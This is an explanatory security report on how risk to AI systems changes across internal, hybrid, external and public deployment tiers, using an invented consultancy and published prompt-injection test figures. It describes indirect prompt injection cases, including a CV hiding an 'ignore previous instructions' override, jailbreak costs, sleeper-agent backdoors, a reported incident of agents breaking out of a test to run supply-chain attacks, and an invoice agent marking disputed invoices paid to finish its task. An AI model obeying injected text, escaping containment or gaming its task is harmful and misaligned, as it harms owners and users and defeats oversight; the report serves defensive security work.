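# Internal, hybrid, external and public AI systems: how security risk changes with exposure, and the controls each level needs

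## What internal, hybrid, external and public mean for an AI system

An AI system's exposure is who can put something into it and what it can reach. A chatbot on a hospital server that only the hospital's nurses can use has a different exposure from a chatbot on an airline's website that anyone can ask about luggage, even if both contain the same model. An attacker needs a way in and something worth reaching, so it makes sense to establish a system's exposure before choosing protections. One way to sort systems by exposure uses four tiers: internal, hybrid, external and public. People commonly expect risk to rise in that order, but there are exceptions.

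### The system and its parts

The terms internal, hybrid, external and public describe an AI system, which includes more than its model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define a model as trained parameters plus an architecture, which is roughly a very large file of numbers and the plan for computing with them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. They reached these definitions after screening 896 academic papers and reading more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, many of which left the boundary between the two terms unclear. That boundary can decide who is to blame. In a Chinese case about the companion app AlienChat, the court blamed the system's developers for obscene output, not the underlying model, because it found that system-level components had elicited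 the behaviour.

Many components besides the model affect an AI system's security. Red Hat, a software company that sells a platform for running AI, includes prompts, document search, memory, external tools, logs, user interfaces and the underlying infrastructure, and maintains that many real incidents happen around the model rather than inside it. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* traces most real-world failures to the "glue code" that joins the parts. Neither source gives a count, so the proportion is unknown, but the mechanism is clear. A model alone turns text into more text, and it can't leak the contents of a mailbox until someone connects it to that mailbox. *AI Security Overview*, from the security non-profit OWASP, concludes that a finding about a model's security does not automatically apply to the application, tools or deployment around it.

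In this report, "AI system" means a model plus the software, data, tools, accounts and network connections it runs with. Its *interaction surface* is everything through which people, content or other systems can affect it, or it can affect them. For a simple chatbot, that might be a text box and a folder of documents.

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. For example, if a user asks for a trip to Leeds, the agent looks up trains, picks one, pays for it and puts it in the calendar. The glossary of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), similarly defines an agent as a system that directs its own actions toward a goal set from outside. The line is blurry in practice, and OWASP treats agency as a spectrum, from mild cases, such as a camera that opens a door, to software that plans and runs in a loop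 without any human involved. The term has no legal definition in the EU, according to the European Commission's help desk for the AI Act, though an agent will normally count as an AI system because it has some form of interface.

### The basic security terms

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. An office reception desk and a login page are both examples. AI systems also have trust boundaries that their users don't see. For example, a company chatbot can answer questions from company documents that its model wasn't trained on. The software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. OWASP divides this process into five stages (collecting the documents, indexing them, retrieving passages, inserting them into the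 prompt, and generating the answer) and places a separate trust boundary at each.

A *connector* is software that lets an AI system read from or act in another system, often with stored credentials. For example, an assistant that can move meetings has a connector to the calendar and stored credentials that give it access.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it and indirect if it sits in content that the model reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives an example of the indirect kind. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The candidate can do this without ever using the system himself, because the system will read his CV.

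David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Programmers can properly prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in its prompt. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix this weakness. Filters and training make an attack harder, but the rest of the system has to handle the remaining risk.

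A *control* is any technical or organisational measure that makes harm less likely or smaller, such as a password or a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Many controls follow the principle of *least privilege*, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. For example, a cleaner's card might open only one floor, and only between six and eight in the evening. NIST's entry on least privilege extends the principle to processes acting on behalf of users, a description that fits agents.

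The remaining terms concern containment. A *sandbox* is an environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it, like a spare laptop with no network connection used to open suspicious attachments. *Egress* is traffic that leaves a network or system. A sent email is egress, and so is a request for a picture on someone else's web server, which can carry stolen data in the picture's address. Containment is meant to limit the *blast radius*, the harm that could follow if one system fails or an attacker takes it over. OWASP advises designers to assume that some injections will get past the filters and to limit the blast radius.

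### The four tiers

The definitions below depend on three terms. The *owner* is the organisation that runs the system and is accountable for it. *Staff* are the people, including contractors, who work under the owner's rules and on its accounts. To *use* a system is to send it requests and get results back.

| Tier | Who uses it | What it touches | Question that separates it from the next tier |
|---|---|---|---|
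| Internal | Only the owner's staff | Only hardware, networks, data and tools that the owner controls | Does it connect to any system, tool or content from a third party? If yes, it is at least hybrid. |
| Hybrid | Only the owner's staff | Third-party systems, tools or content as well | Can anybody outside the staff use it? If yes, it is at least external. |
| External | Identified outsiders too, such as customers or partners with accounts | Whatever the owner has connected | Can somebody use it whom the owner cannot identify? If yes, it is public. |
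| Public | Anyone | Whatever the owner has connected | None: this is the last tier. |

These are working definitions, since no published standard appears to use exactly these four labels. The nearest published division, in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, has only two lists of protections, one for external or customer-facing products and one for internal operations, so a client under contract and an anonymous visitor fall into the same category. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also uses two categories. It defines deployment as internal when only the organisation that developed the system can use it, and external when customers or the public can. Neither division has a separate category for a staff tool that reads outside content. Stanford Law School's *AI Classification* (2022) makes a similar distinction, between systems that refer to internal datasets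 and systems that also refer to external ones, but its next level adds minimal human intervention and does not consider who the users are. *CORTEX* (2025) gives exposure a numerical score, which is higher for systems with wide external reach than for internal tools.

The reason to use four labels instead of two is that the extra distinctions mark where an owner's options change. An owner can identify a client, bill them and end their contract, but can't do any of this with a casual public user. A staff assistant that reads only the owner's handbook takes in text written by colleagues, while one that reads the web takes in text that anyone could have written.

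The four labels combine what a system connects to and who uses it into one scale. Connections separate internal from hybrid systems, while users separate hybrid from external and external from public. An external system may therefore answer from a fixed set of the owner's own pages or hold keys to half a dozen suppliers' systems. Red Hat gives the hypothetical example of a customer-support chatbot that searches internal documents. A customer asks an ordinary question, the search retrieves a malicious document, and hidden instructions in it make the chatbot leak internal data. Anyone who classes a system as external or public should note its connections next to the label.

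NIST's list of attacker capabilities fits this two-part structure fairly well. An attacker with *query access* can send prompts to the model. An attacker with *resource control* can change a document or web page that the model will read. Moving from an internal to a hybrid system can give outsiders resource control, and moving to an external or public system gives them query access. Staff already have query access to an internal system, so it too has possible attackers.

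### One assistant in four tiers

Tarnbrook, an invented engineering consultancy with 2,000 employees, takes a single assistant through all four tiers.

Tarnbrook begins with an internal system, an assistant that answers staff questions from the employee handbook, such as how much parental leave there is or who approves a new laptop. Tarnbrook runs a downloaded model on its own servers. Only employees can log in, and the assistant can read the handbook and do nothing else.

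Staff like the assistant and ask for more, so the engineers connect it to company email, where it can find a hotel confirmation or summarise a long thread. They also connect it to a travel supplier's booking system, with a stored credential that lets it buy tickets. The assistant is now an agent. Its users are still the same 2,000 people, but it reads text that strangers wrote and acts in a system that another company runs, which makes it hybrid.

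Next, Tarnbrook makes the assistant external by opening it to its client firms, whose project managers get named accounts and ask about site rules and schedules. Some months later, the assistant becomes public when the company puts it on its website without a login.

Nobody retrained the model, and all the changes were in other components, so engineers who tested the model thoroughly at the handbook stage would know little about the system on the website. The email connector and the booking credential stay in place at each step unless somebody removes them. David C judges the risk of an injected system with tools by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. If nothing is removed from the website version of Tarnbrook's assistant, a stranger could have access to staff email and a company travel account.

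### Three awkward cases

**A staff-only assistant on a vendor's model.** Suppose Tarnbrook had rented access to a vendor's model instead of running its own. The assistant would be hybrid, even if only staff used it and it read only the handbook, because every question would go to computers the vendor operates, along with the accompanying handbook passages. Under OWASP's division of responsibilities, the supplier runs the model and the machinery that serves it, while the customer must still secure the application, prompts, retrieved data, identities, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring. A firm that runs somebody else's model on its own machines must also handle isolation and patching. Its assistant can be internal, although the origin of the model file remains a supply-chain concern.

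If the vendor promises by contract not to keep the prompts, the risk is lower but the tier stays the same. The tier describes the exposure that controls have to address, and the promise is one of those controls.

OWASP also advises recording responsibilities for each component instead of putting one label on the whole product, since a product often mixes a hosted model with others that the firm runs or adapts itself. This is a reasonable objection to tiers, and component records are the right way to divide up the work. A tier only describes how open the system is as a whole, which is determined by its most exposed component.

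**A staff-only assistant that reads incoming email** is also hybrid, because its users are internal but the email comes from outside. Anyone who knows or guesses an employee's address can put text in front of the model, so the assistant is about as open to outside content as a public chatbot. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between two developers: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the model should not have access to the firm's booking system while it reads email from someone who isn't allowed to use that system.

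The classification changes if the assistant replies to senders by itself. A stranger can then send it a request and get a result, which counts as using the system, so the assistant is public even though it has no web page. If it replies only to clients whose identity the firm has reliably checked, it is external.

**A customer service where anyone can open an account** is public under the definitions if signing up takes only an email address and a minute, because the company doesn't know who is behind the address. This is true even if the company thinks of its users as customers. A practical check is whether the company can keep out someone who abuses the service. It can do so by closing the account of a client under contract, but if the same person can quickly return with a new email address, the login does little to restrict access.

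Many services fall between these extremes. A payment card roughly identifies the person behind an account, and a phone number does so less reliably. If the owner is unsure whether it could identify its users, it is safer to label the service public, because a mistake would then only mean some unnecessary controls.

### Other things with similar names

Several neighbouring schemes use the same words, and the confusion can be expensive.

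*Public cloud* and *hybrid cloud* describe where software runs. A public cloud is a set of data centres in which many customers rent computers, and a hybrid cloud combines rented computers with the customer's own. Joint government guidance from April 2024, hosted on the website of the FBI's internet-crime centre, IC3, uses "hybrid" in this sense when it lists on-premises, cloud and hybrid infrastructure. A staff-only assistant can run in a public cloud without being a public system. Whether it can still be internal depends on how one reads "hardware that the owner controls". The workable reading is probably that rented machines qualify if the owner alone holds the logins and encryption keys and sets the network rules. A stricter organisation could reasonably call that arrangement hybrid.

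An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone may download. The tier describes the running system, not the model file. Tarnbrook's handbook assistant could use an open-weight model and still be internal, while plenty of public chatbots run on models that their makers never release. Openness does affect security, though. OWASP points out that attackers who have a copy of the model, or of a similar one, can prepare their attacks on it without anyone noticing. To carry out those attacks, they need a way to reach the running system.

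Data labels can mislead because public data needs the least protection, while a public system has the widest exposure. *Data Classification Levels Explained* (Glauser, 2026) lists the usual four data levels, from least to most sensitive, as public, internal, confidential and restricted. Restricted data in a public system is the main concern.

*AI security posture management* products are monitoring tools that keep an inventory of an organisation's models, prompts and agents and check for weak settings. An organisation could use one in any of the four tiers.

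Of these neighbouring classifications, the EU AI Act's risk classes matter most because they carry legal duties. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page says that a system's class depends on its intended purpose, and lists software that analyses and filters job applications as a high-risk use. Such a tool can be high-risk in law even if only three people in a personnel office use it, while a public chatbot that gives a shop's opening hours may carry few duties beyond telling people that it is a chatbot. Keeping a system in-house does not clearly take it outside the Act either. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that internal systems fall within the Act's scope, though only "arguably". Kwon and Casper read the Act's wording on systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the same way, with a narrow exception for systems that exist solely for scientific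 research and development.

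## Why risk is said to rise with exposure, and when it does not

The case for expecting risk to rise from internal to public systems has four premises:

1. At each tier, more outsiders can reach the system.
2. The more people can reach it, the more attempts they make to misuse it.
3. More attempts produce more successes.
4. The harm from each success does not fall by enough to offset the larger number of successes.

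If all four premises are true, total harm rises with the tier. The argument is a decent rule of thumb, but premise 4 is false for some systems, and then an internal system can be more dangerous than a more exposed one.

The argument also covers only deliberate attacks by outsiders. It leaves out dishonest employees, honest mistakes and agents that cause harm without an attacker. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes such agents breaking out of an internal OpenAI test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

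### Objections to the premises

An outsider doesn't need an account to reach a system, which weakens premise 1. Tarnbrook's assistant already read email from outsiders when only staff could use it, so giving logins to client firms barely changes how many people could attack it. But a login makes an attacker more effective, because they can read the assistant's reply, adjust the wording and try again. Someone who hides an instruction in an email usually can't see what the assistant did with it.

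*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a set of prompt injection tests built around web pages, indicates how much attackers gain from being able to retry. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts, revising the text in response to the agent, the range rose to between 31% and 95%. Part of that increase comes from having more tries, but for some models it is much too large for extra tries alone to explain.

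As for premise 2, people who can reach a system won't necessarily want to attack it. A village bakery's public chatbot may go years without an attack, while a bank's internal payments agent could be worth months of a criminal's time. Real attacks on the open web also look fairly amateur so far. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two searches, by Google and the security firm Forcepoint, for web pages with hidden instructions to AI agents. The searches found pranks, attempts to manipulate search results and a few attempts at payment fraud, but no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

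Still, an attacker doesn't have to choose a target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's report on its tests of the model, gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can compromise every agent that summarises it. A malicious web page can likewise compromise any agent that reads it, and Google found 32% more malicious cases in its scans in February 2026 than in November 2025. These attacks reach hybrid systems as easily as public ones. The number of attempts tends to grow with access, but it also depends on what an attacker could gain and what the system reads.

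Premise 3 is almost trivially true for a system that never changes, since extra attempts can't undo earlier successes. But extra attempts may not add any successes if the system has no weakness to find. Willison (2026), a software developer, discusses a test in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection all failed, and he thinks developers' training has made these attacks much harder. He still wouldn't deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 6,000 would also be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 0.05% per attempt. At that rate, another 10,000 attempts would produce about five successes on average.

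Attackers can also succeed by resending the same prompt, because a model's responses are partly random. The security firm Pangea ran a month-long contest in 2025 in which more than 800 people made nearly 330,000 attempts. According to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2025), about one attempt in ten got past basic guardrails, and a prompt that had failed once could succeed when resent unchanged.

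Longer conversations usually help the attacker as well, but not always. In SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rises from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for conversations. The rate against Amazon's Nova Micro falls from 64.9% to 30.9%.

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Owners who expect strangers to use a public chatbot often give it very little access, whereas internal systems tend to have wide privileges. Forcepoint's researchers similarly distinguish a browser assistant that can only summarise, which they consider low-risk, from one that can send emails, run commands or make payments. The most damaging attacks may also be the hardest to carry out successfully. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, adaptive attackers achieved 40.57% of their goals against Claude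 Sonnet 5 when they only wanted to change its answer, but 7.90% when they wanted it to change something in an application.

However, a system that opens to the public can keep its old privileges, as Tarnbrook's website assistant did. Some harms also grow with the audience. A false answer about scaffolding loads misleads one engineer on an internal system and perhaps hundreds of people on a website. Whether the harm per success falls far enough therefore depends on the individual system, not only on its tier.

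### Four directions of exposure

It is easier to see why systems in one tier differ if exposure is split into four questions:

- Who can send the system requests?
- Whose content does the model read?
- What can the system reach?
- Who relies on its output?

Attackers reach the system through requests and content, so these largely determine how many attacks they attempt and how well they can adapt them. The damage from a successful attack depends mostly on what the system can reach. Reliance matters even without an attacker, because people can act on a wrong answer. Other programs may also rely on the system's answers, and RAND lists passing a model's output straight into other systems without validation among the common failures.

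The four tiers merge these questions into one scale, so the answers can differ greatly between two systems in the same tier. The table compares two hybrid and two public versions of Tarnbrook's assistant.

| System | Tier | Who sends requests | Whose content it reads | What it can reach | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook assistant on a vendor's model | Hybrid | Staff | The firm's own | The handbook | Staff |
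| Email and travel assistant | Hybrid | Staff | Anyone who emails the staff | Mailboxes and a travel account | Staff and the travel supplier |
| Chatbot that gives opening hours | Public | Anyone | The firm's own | One page of text | Visitors |
| Website assistant with its old connectors | Public | Anyone | Anyone who emails the staff | Mailboxes and a travel account | Visitors, clients and the travel supplier |

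The email and travel assistant is two exposure tiers below the opening-hours chatbot, but it clearly poses the greater risk. An attacker who takes over the assistant may be able to read a client's confidential designs, while one who takes over the chatbot can make it give the wrong closing time.

An attack's chance of success can also depend on what the system interacts with. The technology news site VentureBeat compares two of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated software through a graphical interface, as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With added safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

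### The arithmetic of attempts

Suppose that each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All of N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The expected number of successes is simply N × p. With p at 0.1%, or one in a thousand, the results are as follows.

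| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | About 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | About 99.995% | 10 |

A defence that stops 999 attacks out of 1,000 protects well against ten attempts but hardly at all against 10,000. To keep the chance of a breach at 1% over 10,000 attempts, the owner would need to cut each attempt's chance of success from one in 1,000 to about one in a million.

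Real attempts are rarely independent, partly because attackers learn from one another. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) follows players who attack each other's defences with prompt injections. After a successful attack, the targeted player used the same text against someone else within seven days in 10.0% of cases, compared with 0.72% after a failed one.

A shared attack can raise p for everyone who comes later, because the first success may take hundreds of attempts and the next only one or two. The safety non-profit FAR.AI tested models for *universal jailbreaks*, which are ways of phrasing requests that get a model to answer more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable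 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. Jailbreaks differ from instructions hidden in an email, but sharing them can raise p in the same way.

Defenders also learn from attacks. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find weaknesses, then trains its models against them. One early attack it found fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

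But a fix may cover less than it seems to. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained two copies of a small model, each on attacks from a different tool. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but the copy trained on the larger set did worse against new attacks. Attackers hijacked it on up to 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The test had only 40 tasks, all chosen because they were known weak spots, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern. The researchers think many of the attacks reworded the same few tricks, which would mean that thousands of attempts may include only a handful of different ones.

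### Measured success by number of attempts

Few developers publish results that readers can compare with the formula. VentureBeat found that, as of June 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score and Google's and Meta's cards gave no figure. OpenAI has since published more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. These are rates per attempt in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability that a real system will be breached.

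Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 has more detail. The security firm Gray Swan ran the card's main test, which it had created with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. The attacks came from public competitions. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. For the test, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked on many models and arranged them into 37 scenarios, in which a successful injection would leak private data, destroy files, take over a system or move money.

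Only 0.1% of single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. An attacker had a 0.7% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 1.0% chance in 15. The chance in 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. The comparison isn't perfectly even because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, while other developers' public services may have included some.

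A second test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Shade had practised on these scenarios against earlier Claude models. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 scenarios. Adding probes, which inspect content before the model acts on it, reduced these figures to 2.05% and 18 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade. With the probes still in place, it succeeded in 12.80% of attempts and at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic regards these conditions as unusually favourable to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the target in such detail and risk detection with every attempt.

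The next table compares some of these results with the formula. It also includes a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column uses the success rate per attempt as p. For the *BrowseSafe++* rows, p is the success rate of the original injection, before the attacker revised it.

| Model and test | Attempts | Success per attempt | Measured chance of at least one success | Chance by the formula |
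|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | 15 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Fable 5.1 with probes, first Shade test (Anthropic) | 200 | 2.05% | 45% | 98% |
| Sonnet 5, adaptive attacker (*BrowseSafe++*) | Up to 64 | 2.05% | 31% | 73% |
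| GPT-5.5, adaptive attacker (*BrowseSafe++*) | Up to 64 | 0.49% | 65% | 27% |
| Kimi K2, adaptive attacker (*BrowseSafe++*) | Up to 64 | 0.59% | 95% | 32% |

The formula is fairly close for 15 attempts. The gap for Fable 5.1 may be only rounding, since five of 7,124 runs succeeded, which is closer to 0.07% than 0.1%. For 100 or 200 attempts, the formula predicts near-certain success, but the measured figures are much lower.

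The main reason is probably that an average hides the difference between weak and strong targets. Suppose a firm has ten systems. Nine resist every attack, and the tenth falls to 10% of attempts. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula gives a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts on a system picked at random. The true chance is 10%, because only one of the ten systems can be breached.

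*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this mathematically. Let s be the chance that a model responds safely to a given prompt. It responds safely k times in a row with probability s^k, and the attacker's chance of failing all k times is the average of s^k over all prompts. That average shrinks exponentially with k if s is the same for every prompt, but much more slowly if s varies and is often very close to 1. For example, an attacker has a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row if s is always one half, but a 9% chance if s is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

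The results for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 are well above the formula's predictions, probably because the attacker learned and made better attempts after the first. The formula therefore overstates the danger when an attacker keeps repeating an attack on a target that resists it, and understates the danger when the attacker can observe the system and adapt. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) does report nearly independent attempts, in a test on a small model that obeyed about half of the injected instructions. When the attacker sent the same prompt each time, the chance of success within ten attempts was 93.6%, a little below the 99.9% that the formula gives for p of one half.

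Even the success rate per attempt depends on which attacks and scenarios are tested. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's July figures for Opus 5, which were 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. In the September card, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, the figures for the same model were 0.4% and 4.8%. The rate also depends on the software around the model. In the first Shade test without probes, Anthropic's safety filters sent 95% of the answered requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

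The choice of model makes a larger difference than any of this. Gray Swan now runs a public tracker that includes newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Fifteen attempts is also not many for a determined person. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest to hijack an email assistant, counted how many submissions successful teams made before their first success. The average was 89 against a text classifier and 506 against a second language model that judged the input. Some teams needed far more and others only a few.

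### When the order reverses

Risk depends on the cost of each success as well as the number of successes. Suppose Tarnbrook has an internal agent with access to its payroll and bank accounts, and a public chatbot with access to very little. People try to misuse the internal agent ten times a year and the chatbot 10,000 times, and p is 0.1% for both. Each success costs Tarnbrook £5 million if it is on the internal agent and £20,000 if it is on the chatbot. These figures are invented.

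| | Attempts | Loss per success | Expected successes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal agent | 10 | £5 million | 0.01 | About £50,000 |
| Public chatbot, fixed after the first success | Up to 10,000 | £20,000 | About 1 | About £20,000 |
| Public chatbot, never fixed | 10,000 | £20,000 | 10 | About £200,000 |

If Tarnbrook notices the first successful attack on the chatbot and fixes the weakness, the internal agent has the higher expected loss, even though attackers try the chatbot a thousand times as often. If nobody notices, the chatbot costs four times as much as the internal agent. The expected loss per attempt is £5,000 on the internal agent and £20 on the chatbot, so an unfixed chatbot would cost as much as the agent only if it faced 250 times as many attempts, or 2,500 a year.

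The fixed case assumes an immediate and complete repair, which is optimistic. If another 1,000 attempts arrive before the engineers finish, Tarnbrook should expect one more successful attack and another £20,000 loss. If the fix blocks only one wording of an attack, other weaknesses remain. Three successes would cost £60,000, which is more than the expected loss from the internal agent.

The value of p would probably also differ between the two systems. An employee knows what the internal agent can do and how colleagues normally phrase their requests, so an insider's attempt may well be more likely to succeed than a stranger's. At 1% per attempt, the expected loss on the internal agent would be about £500,000, which is more than the chatbot would cost even if nobody ever fixed it.

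These figures include only Tarnbrook's own losses. If the chatbot gives hundreds of visitors dangerous advice about scaffolding, most of the harm falls on other people, and a calculation based on the firm's accounts will leave it out unless someone adds a figure for it.

An average also shows little about how losses are spread over the years. With p at 0.1%, the internal agent causes no loss in about 99 years out of 100 and a £5 million loss in the other, while the unfixed chatbot costs close to £200,000 in most years. A firm that could afford to lose £200,000 a year but would go bankrupt after losing £5 million has good reason to protect the internal agent first.

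## Internal systems: staff, company data and company networks

An internal system's main protection is that strangers can't reach it. Tarnbrook's handbook assistant takes requests only from employees and reads only what the company wrote. To attack it, an outsider must first steal an employee's login or break into the network. This keeps out most anonymous attackers and stops mass probing, in which attackers run the same tests automatically against thousands of systems.

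Only a few people can still misuse the assistant, and Tarnbrook knows who they are. But they already have a working account, they know where the company keeps its data, and their presence raises no suspicion. An outsider with a stolen password gets most of the same advantages. The system also loses the protection of having few, known users if it is open to the internet without its owner's knowledge, as some supposedly internal tools have been.

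### Malicious and careless staff

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence about insider threats into means, motive and opportunity. The paper is for companies that develop advanced AI, but the division works for any employer. Vetting and decent management affect motive, while an AI system mostly changes means and opportunity. A departing engineer who wanted a list of every client's unresolved complaints once had to know which folders to look in and then read for days. If an assistant can search all the project files, the engineer can ask for the list in one sentence.

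Access restrictions do little to stop people from misusing access they need for their jobs. Tarnbrook's head of personnel must be able to read the salary file, so no permission check will stop her from selling it. The company can keep the number of such people small, record what they open and require a second person to approve bulk exports. Delaney and colleagues want AI developers to report how many people hold each level of access, and an ordinary firm could usefully count this too. They want details of insider defences to go only to regulators, since a published description would help a malicious insider plan around them.

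Employees can expose confidential data through carelessness. Someone might paste a client's confidential tender into the assistant without knowing that the whole IT department can read its conversation logs. Someone else might forward a summary without noticing that it includes another client's prices.

### How over-broad retrieval leaks a salary file

An assistant can also disclose a document to an employee who was never supposed to see it. Suppose an engineer at Tarnbrook connects the handbook assistant to the entire personnel drive, so that it can answer more questions. The drive holds the handbook, the pension guide and a spreadsheet of everyone's salary, which only six people can open. Owen, a junior engineer, isn't one of them. The leak happens in six steps:

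1. The indexing software logs in to the drive with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The engineer has given this account access to every folder.
2. The software copies each document, cuts it into short passages and stores them in a search index. The copies don't carry the access restrictions of the original files.
3. Owen asks what senior engineers earn.
4. The assistant searches the index for the passages closest in meaning to his question. The best matches are rows from the salary spreadsheet.
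5. The assistant puts those rows into the model's prompt, along with the question.
6. The model answers accurately, with names and amounts.

The leak happens because the software reads and searches with the service account's permissions and never checks Owen's. Owen hasn't attacked anything, and each component has worked as its makers intended.

To prevent this, the index has to record who may open each passage's source document. In step 4, the assistant then sends Owen's identity with the search, which covers only documents he could open himself. The best remaining match might be the handbook's page on pay grades. The model can't reveal the salary rows, however Owen words his question, because it never receives them.

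The check works less well in other places. An engineer could instruct the model not to discuss salaries, but the rows would still be in the prompt, and a persistent user might get them out. A filter on the answers might catch "£62,000" but miss "about twice what you earn". Removing forbidden passages after the search is safer, but it can ruin the answer. If the software picks the five best passages and all five come from the spreadsheet, Owen gets nothing, even if the page on pay grades ranked sixth.

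The permissions stored in the index can also be out of date. If the personnel department restricts a file on Tuesday and the index still has Monday's permissions, the file stays exposed until the next update. Looking up permissions during each search avoids this but slows answers. Saved answers need the same check, or the assistant might give Owen a reply that it first wrote for the head of personnel.

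Permission checks can't correct permissions that are already wrong. If somebody saved a copy of the spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, Owen is technically allowed to read it. Before the assistant arrived, he would have had to come across it by chance, but now the assistant will find it when he asks a single question. Tarnbrook should look for files like this before it indexes the drive.

### Poisoned data and software

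Even a strictly internal system contains parts that other people made. Tarnbrook downloaded its model, and its engineers installed software libraries to run it. A malicious library can read whatever the server can read. A tampered model is harder to detect, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting the billions of numbers in it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared, and the behaviour survived later safety training.

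Documents can also bring in hostile text. If an employee saves a supplier's PDF in a folder that the assistant searches, an outsider's words reach the model. A folder that regularly receives such files makes the assistant hybrid, even if its owner classes it as internal. Poisoned text can come from inside the company too. Anyone who can edit the handbook can raise the stated limit for expenses that don't need approval, and the assistant will repeat the false limit to 2,000 people.

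Tarnbrook can reduce these risks by restricting who may edit the source documents, installing software only from copies its engineers have checked, and testing new versions on an isolated machine. None of these measures reliably catches a well-hidden backdoor, so the risk also depends on what a compromised server could reach and whether it could send anything out.

### Agents that act beyond their task

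An agent can do damage without anyone attacking it. Suppose a finance clerk builds an agent to clear overdue invoices and gives it permission to edit the accounts. The agent might mark disputed invoices as paid because that clears the list fastest. Neither the clerk's instructions nor the agent's permissions rule this out.

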